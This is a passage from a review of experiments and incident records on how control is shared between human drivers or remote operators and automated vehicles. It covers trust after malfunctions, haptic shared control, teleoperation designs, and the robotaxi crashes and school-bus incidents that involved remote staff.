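In the third experiment, 42 drivers faced four kinds of hazard on each of four days, spread over a month. On the first day, without assistance, they crashed in 77 of 168 tests. With the adaptive system, crashes fell to 26 on the second day, 8 on the third and none on the fourth. The last two days began with practical training in how to respond to the system. The drivers' trust dropped after they first experienced the system and then recovered.

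Practice removed the remaining collisions, which is encouraging for systems that leave drivers some authority. But the same kinds of hazard came back every day, and no group practised without the training. Drivers may have learned to expect a car in the blind spot, which would make any system look better.

None of these experiments tested false alarms, when hard protection could do the most damage. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (roughly, "Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), describes a case where the car detects one danger but misses a worse one. A petrol tanker brakes suddenly, too close ahead for the driver to stop, and the driver swerves towards the next lane, where another car is approaching. Hard protection would keep the driver behind the tanker and could cause a collision with it. The car would need to compare the two possible collisions before blocking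 the swerve, but the systems in the first experiment could not detect a vehicle braking ahead.

### Trust after takeover requests and malfunctions

Drivers may trust a car less after it asks them to take over, even if it is working as designed and has reached the limit of its abilities. In one simulator experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove and overtook by itself, and they repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7. Everyone received two takeover requests. For about half of the participants, the car also malfunctioned midway, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the roadside.

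A second experiment, with 47 people, left out the takeover requests and tested whether advance information protects trust. Some participants learned that reflections, for example from the white side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. They also practised with a malfunction before the main drive.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | Before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
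| First takeover request, group without malfunction | 5.51 | 5.21 | 5.33 |
| First takeover request, group with malfunction later | 5.53 | 5.35 | 5.69 |
| Malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second takeover request, group without malfunction | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second takeover request, group with malfunction earlier | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Malfunction without information in advance | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
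| Malfunction with information in advance | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust recovered quickly after the malfunctions. It rose gradually while the car worked without problems, and by the end of the automated drive, people who had experienced a malfunction trusted the car about as much as the others did. As in Violette and colleagues' betting experiment with a robot arm, the failure was harmless and people then had to watch the machine work again.

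The second takeover request had a longer effect on trust than the first. Drivers may have decided that such requests would keep coming. But they rated their trust only once after the second request, at the end of the session, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have recovered later.

Information in advance seems to have prevented most of the drop in trust after a malfunction, and it did not significantly lower trust at the start. The informed group had received both an explanation and practice, so either could have helped. The explanation probably mattered more, because everyone in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, without learning the reason for it, and their trust still fell. But the groups in the second experiment had only 11 to 13 people each, so a small drop could have gone undetected.

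In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues tested whether people trust a less capable car less. At the University of Iowa, 20 drivers each did two half-hour drives in a large motion simulator. In one drive, the car handled a work zone, missing lane markings and a sharp curve by itself. In the other, it signaled the driver to take over each time, with ten seconds' notice. This less capable car also gave five seconds' notice of a slow vehicle, while the more capable car gave ten. Half the drivers had the more capable car first.

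The drivers rated their comfort 18 times, including twice during practice, and the researchers used this as a rough measure of trust. Some people were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable after a few ratings, and others gradually over the whole session. Neither the order of the drives nor the driver's age or gender had a significant effect on these patterns. The questionnaires after each drive showed no significant difference between the two cars.

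The less capable car always asked for help in time and never put anyone in danger, which may explain this result. Drivers had to work more but had no reason to feel unsafe. Twenty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Comfort is also not quite the same as trust, since a driver can feel relaxed in a simulator while doubting that the car would cope on a real road.

Drivers took manual control an average of 4.1 seconds after an ordinary request, but many needed more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road, and their steering stayed unusually variable for up to 30 seconds. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after taking over. The chance that a driver responds properly in the expected-loss rule should therefore depend on how long they have been back in control, as well as on whether they have touched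 the wheel.

Longer notice did not always give drivers longer to prepare. Before a motorway exit, the car gave three increasingly urgent alerts over 30 seconds. Some drivers took over after about eight seconds, but the largest group waited 22 seconds, until just after the most urgent alert. The drivers were answering trivia questions on a tablet for what they thought was a performance bonus, which gave them a reason to carry on. Someone writing an email in a real car might also wait.

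### Shared or traded control

One argument for never handing over control completely is that the seconds after a handover are risky. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software both apply force to the steering wheel, so each can detect what the other is doing. The wheel still turns the tyres directly, whereas with the blending formula (1 − a)U + aP, an operator can push the joypad one way while the robot goes another.

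A simple version treats the software as a spring that pulls the wheel towards its preferred angle. To hold the wheel at a different angle, the driver needs a torque of

k × (driver's angle − software's angle),

where k is the stiffness of the spring. In a made-up example, k is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, the driver wants to steer 10 degrees to the right, and the software wants 5 degrees to the left. The driver has to hold 15 × 0.2 = 3 newton-metres. Doubling k would double the effort. A low value turns the force into little more than a hint, while a very high one comes close to hard protection. The designer therefore has to decide how much authority the software gets even when driver and car steer together.

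de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, set out a dispute that they had been holding in front of their students for ten years. They start from six known problems with automation: people lose track of the situation or of what mode the machine is in, their skills decline, their workload becomes too low or too high, they change their behaviour, they rely on the machine too much, or they refuse to use it. One of the three argues that haptic shared control can remedy these problems. Another replies that traded control is the most promising way to improve road safety.

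The case for sharing control is that it keeps the driver involved. When the software fails, someone who is already steering does not have to find the wheel, work out which mode the car is in or rebuild a picture of the traffic. Abbink and others have argued that haptic shared control is meant to let people catch the automation's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits, rather than to make driving more precise. The driver also feels a wrong decision by the software as a force in a particular direction, which may be quicker to interpret than an alarm.

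De Winter and a colleague concluded in 2011 that shared control improved driving performance only slightly over driving by hand, which is one argument for trading control instead. Shared control also gives up much of what people want from an automated car, because the driver can't do anything else. In an emergency, the driver may be the one making the mistake, and automatic emergency braking, a form of traded control, works without the driver's cooperation.

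Some of the problems that shared control is meant to solve are also not well established. De Winter and colleagues found little direct evidence that people lose their skills through using automation, partly because a proper test would need one group to give up automation for a long time while another kept using it. They also cite experiments in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness of the situation, because motivated drivers used their spare attention to watch the road.

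The three agree that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. On a quiet motorway, the software makes few mistakes, so constant steering by the driver adds little. On a winding road with parked cars, the driver may have to correct the software so often that full handovers would be exhausting. This compromise is sensible, but there was little direct evidence for it when they wrote. By 2019, researchers had published at least 129 experiments on how fast drivers take over from Level 3 cars, but only a few papers had directly compared shared and traded control.

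George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared haptic shared control with traded control, using 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car kept a constant 50 km/h on a two-lane country road and overtook slower vehicles in the presence of oncoming traffic. Each person drove once by hand, then four times with each type of control, with the automated drives in random order. In traded control, even a light push on the wheel switched off the software's steering, which resumed gradually once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

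In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed them, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. With shared control, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner and their peak force was lower. The shortest time to collision, which measures how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist, was also longer, but only by 0.35 standard deviations.

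The difference in reaction time probably exaggerates the benefit of shared control. In shared control, George and colleagues counted a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the software's. A driver who held the wheel still while the software pulled it would have counted as reacting, perhaps before noticing the motorcyclist. In traded control, they counted a reaction when the driver took authority away from the software. The time to collision is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these definitions. Passive resistance may be an advantage of shared control, since it slows a wrong turn even when the driver reacts late, but it doesn't show that the driver was more alert.

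The experiment was also unlikely to reveal the main weakness of traded control, which is that drivers stop paying attention. The researchers had told participants that the software could cause a collision, and it headed for one in every automated drive, each of which lasted less than two minutes. People who have gone months without a failure may react much more slowly, and the gap between the two kinds of control could be larger or smaller for them. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary and note that neither kind of control was the best available version.

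After each drive, participants rated whether the car had understood their intentions. Ratings were lower when the driver's and the software's forces opposed each other more. But the software followed a recorded path and could not adapt to any driver, so a car can seem to understand a driver just because its path happens to suit them. That impression is a poor reason to rely on the car when something unexpected appears.

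Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. They suggest that late reactions require bigger corrections, which may give drivers a stronger sense of having done something. If so, designers can't use a driver's sense of control as a measure of safety, because a driver who swerves late may feel very much in control even though an earlier, smaller correction would have been better.

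In another simulator study, thirteen drivers found a shared-control system for overtaking more useful and satisfying than conventional Level 2 assistance, and it was also safer. The researchers credited its longer and smoother transfers of control.

A car could also combine the two approaches by driving itself on easy stretches and sharing the steering for a while after each handover. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes a simulator experiment in which drivers handled the car less well after a sudden return to manual control. Returning to haptic lane-keeping support instead reduced this problem. Maggi and colleagues' results suggest that the car can keep applying strong steering forces after it has requested a takeover, but should stop sooner or use less force when the driver has chosen to take over.

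## Experiments with remote driving and remote assistance of vehicles

When a car's software reaches its limits and nobody is in the driver's seat to take over, the car stops and sends a request to a control centre. An operator there looks at video from the car's cameras and helps it continue.

A car has stopped behind a delivery van and can pass only by crossing a solid centre line. The table shows how an operator could help under five designs, based on the descriptions in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024).

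| Design | What the operator does | Who makes the final decision | Effect of a delayed or lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote driving | Steers around the van with a wheel and pedals | The operator | The operator reacts to an old picture; if the connection fails, the car has to stop by itself |
| Remote driving with collision avoidance | Steers around the van while the car checks every command | The car, if it predicts a collision | The same, but the car can still avoid obstacles that its own sensors detect |
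| Drawing a path | Draws a line around the van | The operator, or the car if it checks the path | The car can keep following the path it has received |
| Choosing a proposed path | Picks one of the car's suggestions | The operator, but only among those suggestions | The car waits longer for an answer |
| Correcting perception | Marks the space beyond the line as drivable | The car, which plans its own way past | The car waits longer for the correction |

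In a variant of path drawing, the operator sets a few waypoints, and the car checks them and works out the exact movement.

Remote driving needs a continuous stream of commands, while an operator who draws or picks a path sends the car one complete instruction. A short interruption in the connection therefore does less harm with a path, but the operator generally can't change the path once the car has it. If a cyclist then appears from behind a van, the car has to respond by itself.

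### How far a car travels during a delay

At 30 km/h, a car covers 8.3 metres per second. With a total latency of 300 milliseconds, it travels

8.3 × 0.3 = 2.5 metres

between the moment the camera records something and the moment the car responds to a command, even if the operator reacts instantly. If the video accounts for 200 of the 300 milliseconds, the operator sees the road as it was 1.7 metres ago, and the car travels another 0.8 metres before the command takes effect. An operator who needs a second to react adds 8.3 metres, so the car travels almost 11 metres before it starts to brake.

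The same latency matters little when a stationary car is waiting for the operator to give it a path, because it adds 0.3 seconds to a task that may take half a minute.

### Remote driving with automatic collision avoidance

Guarded robots stop when an operator drives them towards a wall, and a remotely driven car can do the same. In *Uncoupled Shared Control Designs for Teleoperation of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, Schimpe (2023) tested one system that only slowed the car when it was heading for an obstacle and another that could also change the steering.

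The steering version repeatedly looks for a speed v and a steering angle δ that are close to the operator's choices, v₀ and δ₀. In simplified form, it minimises

w₁(v − v₀)² + w₂(δ − δ₀)²

among the movements that avoid a collision. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine whether the software prefers to brake or to steer around an obstacle. Because the operator's wheel has no mechanical link to the tyres, the car can steer left while the operator steers right.

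Thirty-two people, none of whom had used such a system before, drove a one-tenth-scale car around a 30-metre circuit with foam cubes as obstacles. They drove for five minutes in each mode, in balanced order, and tried to cover as much distance as possible. Each collision or departure from the track took 30 metres off their total.

Schimpe added a delay of up to 180 milliseconds and varied it, because drivers get used to a constant one. At the average speed under direct control, the car moved about 20 centimetres in 180 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2 metres for a full-size car. The collision avoidance ran on the car and used undelayed sensor data.

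| | Direct control | Automatic braking | Automatic braking and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance (metres) | 338.4 | 292.9 | 265.1 |
| Collisions, all drivers | 43 | 6 | 20 |
| Average score (metres) | 297.1 | 291.1 | 243.5 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 54.9 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Controllability (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Automatic braking prevented 86% of the collisions but shortened the distance driven by 13%, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the score. Braking gives the better result if a collision is counted as worse than losing about 39 metres, or 35 seconds, of driving. On a real road, almost any collision would be worse than that.

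The published scores for the two assisted modes are higher than the published distances and penalties allow. Those figures give at most 287 metres for braking assistance and about 223 metres for braking and steering assistance. With these scores, the ranking stays the same, but the mode with steering looks even worse.

The main problem with the steering assistance was that the software had the positions of the cubes but not the track's boundaries. It sometimes steered the vehicle around the wrong side of a cube and off the track unless the driver braked in time. The vehicle left the track 0.78 times per drive in this mode and rarely in the others. Drivers found small steering corrections useful but larger ones disturbing and hard to predict. Of the 32 drivers, 23 preferred the version that only braked.

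Workload did not differ significantly between the modes. Drivers had practised on the course for six minutes without assistance but had only watched videos of the assisted modes, so the results may understate how well people can drive with assistance. In an earlier experiment by Anderson with 20 people, which Schimpe discusses, automatic steering raised the performance score by a factor of 1.4 and cut collisions from 0.41 to 0.11 per run. Steering assistance can therefore help, but probably only where the software can determine which side of an obstacle is safe.

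All the obstacles on Schimpe's course were stationary. *Risk-Aware Shared Control for Teleoperation of Automated Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Brecht and Diermeyer, 2024) extended the approach to moving traffic. One version of the software uses the time left before a collision, and the other also accounts for hidden road users who might emerge. Both reduced the risk in a proof of concept, but this result does not show how remote drivers respond to the software.

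### When the collision avoidance is wrong

Schimpe did not test a version in which the driver could override the collision avoidance. The obstacles were real foam cubes, so there was little reason to. But a car may request help because its sensors have detected an obstacle that isn't there. If the collision avoidance uses the same sensors, it will also stop the remote driver for that nonexistent obstacle.

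In a workshop, Brecht and colleagues asked eight experts from research and industry to judge six designs. The experts watched simulated videos of five situations and ranked the designs for each situation, with 1 as the best.

| | Phantom obstacle in bad weather | Unmapped roadworks | Badly parked car at a junction | Parked car, solid centre line | Left turn across busy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
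| Direct control | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Driving with collision avoidance | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Drawing a path | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Setting waypoints | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Choosing a proposed path | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Correcting perception | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Driving with collision avoidance ranked last for the phantom obstacle but first for the roadworks and the left turn. It ranked first overall because the experts thought it would work in the widest range of situations. Brecht and colleagues concluded that the driver must be able to correct or overrule the car's perception while driving. They recommended combining this design with path proposals and perception correction.

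The experts thus expected the ability to overrule the car to matter, but their ratings of completion time, mental demand and the risk from operator errors are predictions, because they did not operate any of the systems. User studies would have to include both phantom and real obstacles, because an operator with a poor video link could mistake a pedestrian for a shadow and overrule the car. Letting the operator remove one object while the car keeps avoiding all the others would limit the damage from such a mistake. Schimpe also considers an emergency stop button a minimum requirement, although it would not help the car get past a phantom obstacle.

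Someone inside the car, rather than the automation, can overrule the remote driver. Hans (2025), who works for the remote-driving company Vay, analysed 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver intervened because of the remote driver's performance. As these cases illustrate, operators can still make errors when the automation has no authority, and delayed video can make those errors more likely.

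### Drawing a path, choosing one or correcting perception

In remote assistance, the car keeps control of its speed and avoids collisions, so the operator can help several cars in turn. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people used a mouse to guide one to four simulated cars through motorway roadworks. They drew paths, set waypoints or chose among paths that the car proposed. All the requests for help arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. A car without instructions eventually stopped and blocked its lane. The experiment did not simulate latency.

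In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (2025), Nick, Käppler and Deml compared drawing and waypoints with perception correction. Eighteen people watched films of six real traffic situations and responded with a pen on a touchscreen. To correct the car's perception, they labelled the obstacle as static, moving, or free space.

| Average | Drawing a path | Setting waypoints | Choosing a proposed path | Correcting perception |
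|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colley and colleagues** | | | | |
| Workload (20-point scale) | 9.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 | – |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 58.5 | 65.2 | 82.5 | – |
| **Nick and colleagues** | | | | |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 6.9 | 6.2 | – | 5.0 |
| Usability (another questionnaire) | 5.3 | 4.8 | – | 4.9 |
| Time per request (seconds) | 33.6 | 36.3 | – | 28.1 |

In the roadworks, participants did best on every measure in the table when they chose a proposed path, and they also strayed least from the middle of the lane. They left the most requests unresolved when they had to draw a path, especially with four cars. Participants were most satisfied with path choice. The paper's abstract reports lower satisfaction with it, but lower scores on that scale meant greater satisfaction.

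The task suited a design in which the operator chooses among paths the car proposes. At the default zoom, getting a car through the roadworks took at least three choices, compared with seven inputs with waypoints or ten drawn sections. The experiment also assumed that the car could still find usable paths and lacked only the permission or confidence to take one. If the car has no good path to propose, an operator who can only choose cannot get it through, so drawing or remote driving would still be needed as a fallback.

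Drawing did much better in Nick and colleagues' study, where participants rated it more usable than waypoints. They had a pen instead of a mouse, a single obstacle instead of a long stretch of road, and only one car to manage. Remote driving may involve a similar trade-off between speed and comfort. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), an experiment with a miniature vehicle, participants preferred to enter the path and speed separately, although a steering wheel was faster.

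Correcting perception had a significantly lower workload than drawing a path or setting waypoints, although the abstract says workload did not differ. The differences in time were not significant. The study did not report how often participants chose the wrong label. An operator can label a pedestrian as free space as quickly as they can correctly label a plastic bag, but that mistake could be far more dangerous than drawing a slightly crooked path.

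The number of cars mattered about as much as the design. In the roadworks, average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a critical review, notes that some commercial plans have one operator supervise more than 30 vehicles. Requests would queue even though the vehicles would seldom all need help at once. If each of 30 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the operator is busy a quarter of the time, so about one request in four arrives while the operator is helping another car. A blocked street or a storm could trigger many requests together.

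### Trust

Schimpe, Colley et al. and Nick et al. did not measure trust with a questionnaire, and the expert workshop did not measure it either. These studies therefore provide no evidence on which design operators trust most, or whether their trust matches what the car can do.

Two experiments measured attitudes related to trust. In Schimpe's experiment, 25 of 32 drivers said they felt safer with the assisted mode of their choice than without assistance. This could reflect well-founded trust, but it could also be overtrust, since even the braking version allowed six collisions. Nick and colleagues measured acceptance of their whole workstation, which scored only about 2.1 out of 5 for both usefulness and satisfaction. They attribute the low scores partly to a static prototype and a questionnaire that did not fit the task well.

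The studies also can't show how much operators rely on the automation, because the researchers decided which design each participant used at any moment. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants said they would have liked to switch between designs. Letting participants switch would show when operators leave the planning to the car and when they choose to draw the path themselves.

Overtrust could be a particular problem when operators only approve a vehicle's proposals. In Muslim and colleagues' simulator study, nearly a third of the drivers who approved a lane change had not checked the mirror. A remote operator with several cars waiting has even more reason to accept the first path that looks plausible. Researchers could measure overtrust by including some unsafe proposals and counting how often operators accept them.

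### Choosing by operating environment

Robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox have chosen remote assistance. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) argues that developers often choose it because it is easier to add to their software, and that they should instead start from the situations the vehicle can't handle in its operational design domain.

They work through the example of a truck that drives itself between depots, mostly on motorways:

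- **Roadworks and accident scenes** favour remote driving, because a human can take over the whole task and continue for miles, while an assistant has to resolve one problem after another.
- **Weak mobile coverage** favours remote assistance, because a stationary truck can wait for a delayed answer.
- **Bad weather** favours remote driving when the truck has to keep moving through it, and remote assistance when the truck needs a new route around it.
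- **Sudden moves by other road users** usually leave no time for either, so the truck has to cope alone.

This is a sensible way to frame the choice, but it is based on one example, without measurements, and Hans works for a company that sells remote driving. The experts in Brecht and colleagues' workshop partly support it. They preferred remote driving for the left turn across traffic and remote assistance for the phantom obstacle, but for roadworks they rated the two approaches about equally, and direct control without collision avoidance came only fourth.

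The case for remote driving also depends on whether an operator can take over while the truck is moving. Hans and Walter count this as an advantage over assistance, which requires the truck to stop first, but they do not specify when it would be safe. Colley and colleagues cite Cummings and others, who consider it unsafe to take over within seconds at high speed and limit safe takeovers to stopped vehicles or speeds below about 16 km/h. At 90 km/h, a truck travels 7.5 metres during a latency of 300 milliseconds. If the truck has to stop anyway, remote driving keeps its advantage on long, confusing stretches but loses much of it for brief problems.

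A truck on a remote motorway may also meet roadworks where network coverage is weak. Remote driving would then suit the traffic better than remote assistance, but the network would not support it. The operating environment can therefore rule out remote driving even when remote assistance is inadequate.

### Common definitions

Results are hard to compare when researchers use different names for the same design. Brecht and colleagues class drawing a path as remote driving, while Colley and colleagues class it as remote assistance. Hans and Walter also class it as remote assistance, but cite Brecht and colleagues as their source.

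Shi and colleagues found similar confusion elsewhere. In one United Nations discussion document, "remote management" includes remote driving, but in an academic survey it covers only tasks unrelated to driving, such as talking to passengers. Under SAE's J3016, a "remote driver" can sit inside the vehicle, as long as they are not in the driver's seat using the vehicle's built-in controls.

Under Shi and colleagues' 2026 definitions, an operator who draws a path is providing remote assistance if the car's planning software processes the path, and driving remotely if the path goes straight to the controllers. This distinction also helps explain why path drawing did so badly in the expert workshop. The experts assumed that it didn't include collision avoidance, whereas Colley and colleagues' simulated cars avoided collisions by themselves.

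Shi and colleagues also distinguish continuous remote driving, in which a human drives the whole trip, from event-based remote driving, in which a human takes over only when the automation requests it. Findings about one may not apply to the other, because an operator responding to a request must first find out what is around the car.

The definitions also matter legally, because two systems with the same screen for drawing a path could fall under different rules, depending on whether the car can reject what the operator draws. In 2023, Schimpe concluded that the rules on automated driving did not permit direct remote driving, but did let an operator approve the car's proposals or suggest a manoeuvre for the car to check. Germany has since introduced a legal framework for testing remotely driven vehicles on public roads, effective 1 December 2025, according to the German Aerospace Center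 (DLR, 2025).

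## Records from robots and robotaxis in real use

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours and carried little risk of injury. Robots in disaster zones and robotaxis on public roads face real danger, and a robotaxi fleet drives enough miles to encounter failures too rare to appear in a laboratory. But each event happens only once, under one arrangement of control, so if a remote operator drives a car into a fence, nobody can rerun the event with the software in charge. Companies and regulators also write reports mainly when something goes wrong, so successful remote help usually leaves no public record.

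### Disaster robots

After the 2001 World Trade Center attack, rescuers sent robots under the rubble and into spaces that people and dogs could not enter. Chiou and colleagues write that the operators were tired and short of sleep, had little sensor information because of dust and poor light, and made mistakes.

Tired operators are less likely to notice a hazard in time, which is a reason to let a robot do more by itself. But dust can also block a laser scanner, so the operator and the planner may both have been unreliable at once, unlike in the Birmingham maze. More autonomy might only have replaced the operators' mistakes with the software's.

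In 2011, a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Plant workers inspected the buildings with military-grade robots after only brief training. They typically drove the robots for many hours in protective suits, and some worked while radiation alarms were going off. The robots had autonomous functions, but the workers drove them entirely by teleoperation. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust in autonomous systems, which they consider typical of industries where failures have serious consequences.

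The distrust may have been reasonable. A wrecked reactor building is very different from the places where engineers normally test navigation software, and a robot that gets stuck there is hard to recover. But because the workers used only teleoperation, nobody learned how well the autonomous functions would have worked there. One less risky test would have been to let a robot drive itself back along a corridor it had just come down, which might also have given a tired operator some rest.

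### What remote staff may do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including the US robotaxi operators Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, what their remote staff do. His office compared the replies in a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and published them in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The table shows the arrangements that the three robotaxi companies described in February and March 2026.

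| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers questions, suggests paths | Assesses the scene, suggests paths | Gives advice, changes the path, nudges the car forwards or backwards |
| Remote driving | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph | No | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Can the car reject the help? | Yes | Yes | It must grant access before anyone can drive it remotely |
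| Signal delay | Typically 150 milliseconds from the US and 250 from abroad | 333 milliseconds at worst | Not disclosed |
| How often cars need help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo wrote that nobody had used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's operators can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving. Tesla described limits on speed and acceleration and a check on the connection, but did not mention a check for imminent collisions while the operator is driving. It also gave no figure for delay, which matters much more for remote driving than for advice.

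The companies also differ in what happens when nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck would perform a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and according to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. So the car may carry on without a reply if its software's confidence becomes high enough.

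According to Markey's office, all seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that it tests this with every software release, and gave the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against an industry guideline. Neither the example nor the audit result shows how often a car accepts bad advice.

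### How often cars ask for help

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves.

The number of staff is a poor measure of how often the cars need help, because each request takes an agent only seconds. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. If a request took 10 seconds and the agents were always busy, they could answer about 25,000 an hour, or 4.2 million a week. The fleet drove just over 4 million miles a week, so the agents could have answered about one request per mile. The real rate must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and take breaks, but it could be anything from one every few miles to one every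 few thousand.

An average would also not show surges in requests. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a power outage in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars, but does not say how many were waiting for an agent. If all of them had needed one at once, 70 agents would have had about 23 requests each. At 30 seconds per request, the last cars would have waited more than 11 minutes.

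As well as the frequency of requests, outsiders would need to know how often agents' answers affect the car's behaviour and how often they are wrong. Waymo measures whether its agents answer correctly and how long they take, but its letter doesn't include the results.

### Tesla's remote-operator crashes

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information for most of a year, then released them in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* paraphrases each one. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes a further filing, which brought the number of crashes involving a remote operator to three, out of 22 reports.

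| | Austin, July 2025 | Austin, January 2026 | Houston, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for remote help | The car would not move forward | The safety monitor on board asked for help with navigation | The car had stopped on a dead-end road |
| What happened | It turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | It drove straight into a construction barricade | It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump |
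| Speed | 8 mph | 9 mph | 2 mph |
| Harm | Minor injury | Damage only | Damage only |

Because these reports cover only crashes, every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, and the same would be true of any company. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so the three crashes don't show what share of takeovers end in a collision.

Automatic braking that overrode the operator might have helped in both Austin crashes. It prevented most collisions in Schimpe's experiment, and the fence and barricade stood above the ground, where a car's cameras have a reasonable chance of detecting them. Tesla's 10 mph limit reduces the damage from a crash but would not have prevented either of these, since both cars were already going slower than that. The cars could also have been designed not to hand over control at all, but then they would have stayed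 stuck until someone came to move them.

Each car had a safety monitor on board who could see the surroundings without a video link. The published descriptions contain no information on whether either monitor tried to stop the car. A person in the car can share authority with the remote operator, and may be the better one to defer to in the last few metres.

The Houston crash is harder to judge. Tesla wrote that the car entered the slope while its software was receiving remote support, so it is unclear whether the operator or the software steered it there. The operator was still trying to recover the car when it hit the stump. Automatic braking would probably have made little difference if the car's sensors could not detect the stump either. The low speed helped more, because a car has about 20 times as much kinetic energy at 9 mph as at 2 mph.

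Tesla first listed an operator as "remote" in the Houston report. Anyone who searched NHTSA's data for remote operators would therefore have missed both Austin crashes, even after Tesla released the descriptions.

### Cars that moved off by themselves

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off.

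Waymo explained the cause in a December 2025 recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Its engineers had changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Afterwards, when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove it on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

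The notice attributes these cases to the software and doesn't mention remote staff. The cars had no urgent reason to move, so waiting until the bus switched off its signals would have prevented these cases without anyone's help. Asking a human before moving off might also have prevented some of them. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix that stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the road in these situations.

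### A remote agent's wrong answer

In a case on 12 January 2026, a human had a direct part in the mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.
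2. An empty Waymo car coming from the other direction stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

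Nobody was hit. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report in March.

Deferring less to the human would have helped here, since the car had stopped correctly and moved only after receiving the wrong answer. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The assurance may still hold for suggested paths, because a car can use its sensors to check whether a path is clear. Checking a human's answer is much harder when the car asked the question because its sensor data were ambiguous.

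A car could still give its own evidence some weight. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it is 90% sure the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16.

Even after a very reliable agent answers "No", there is about a one in six chance that the bus is loading. Driving on would make sense only if passing a loading bus were less than about five times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, which is hard to defend when children may be crossing. A "No" from a second agent would lower the probability to 0.4% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same unclear video might well make the same mistake.

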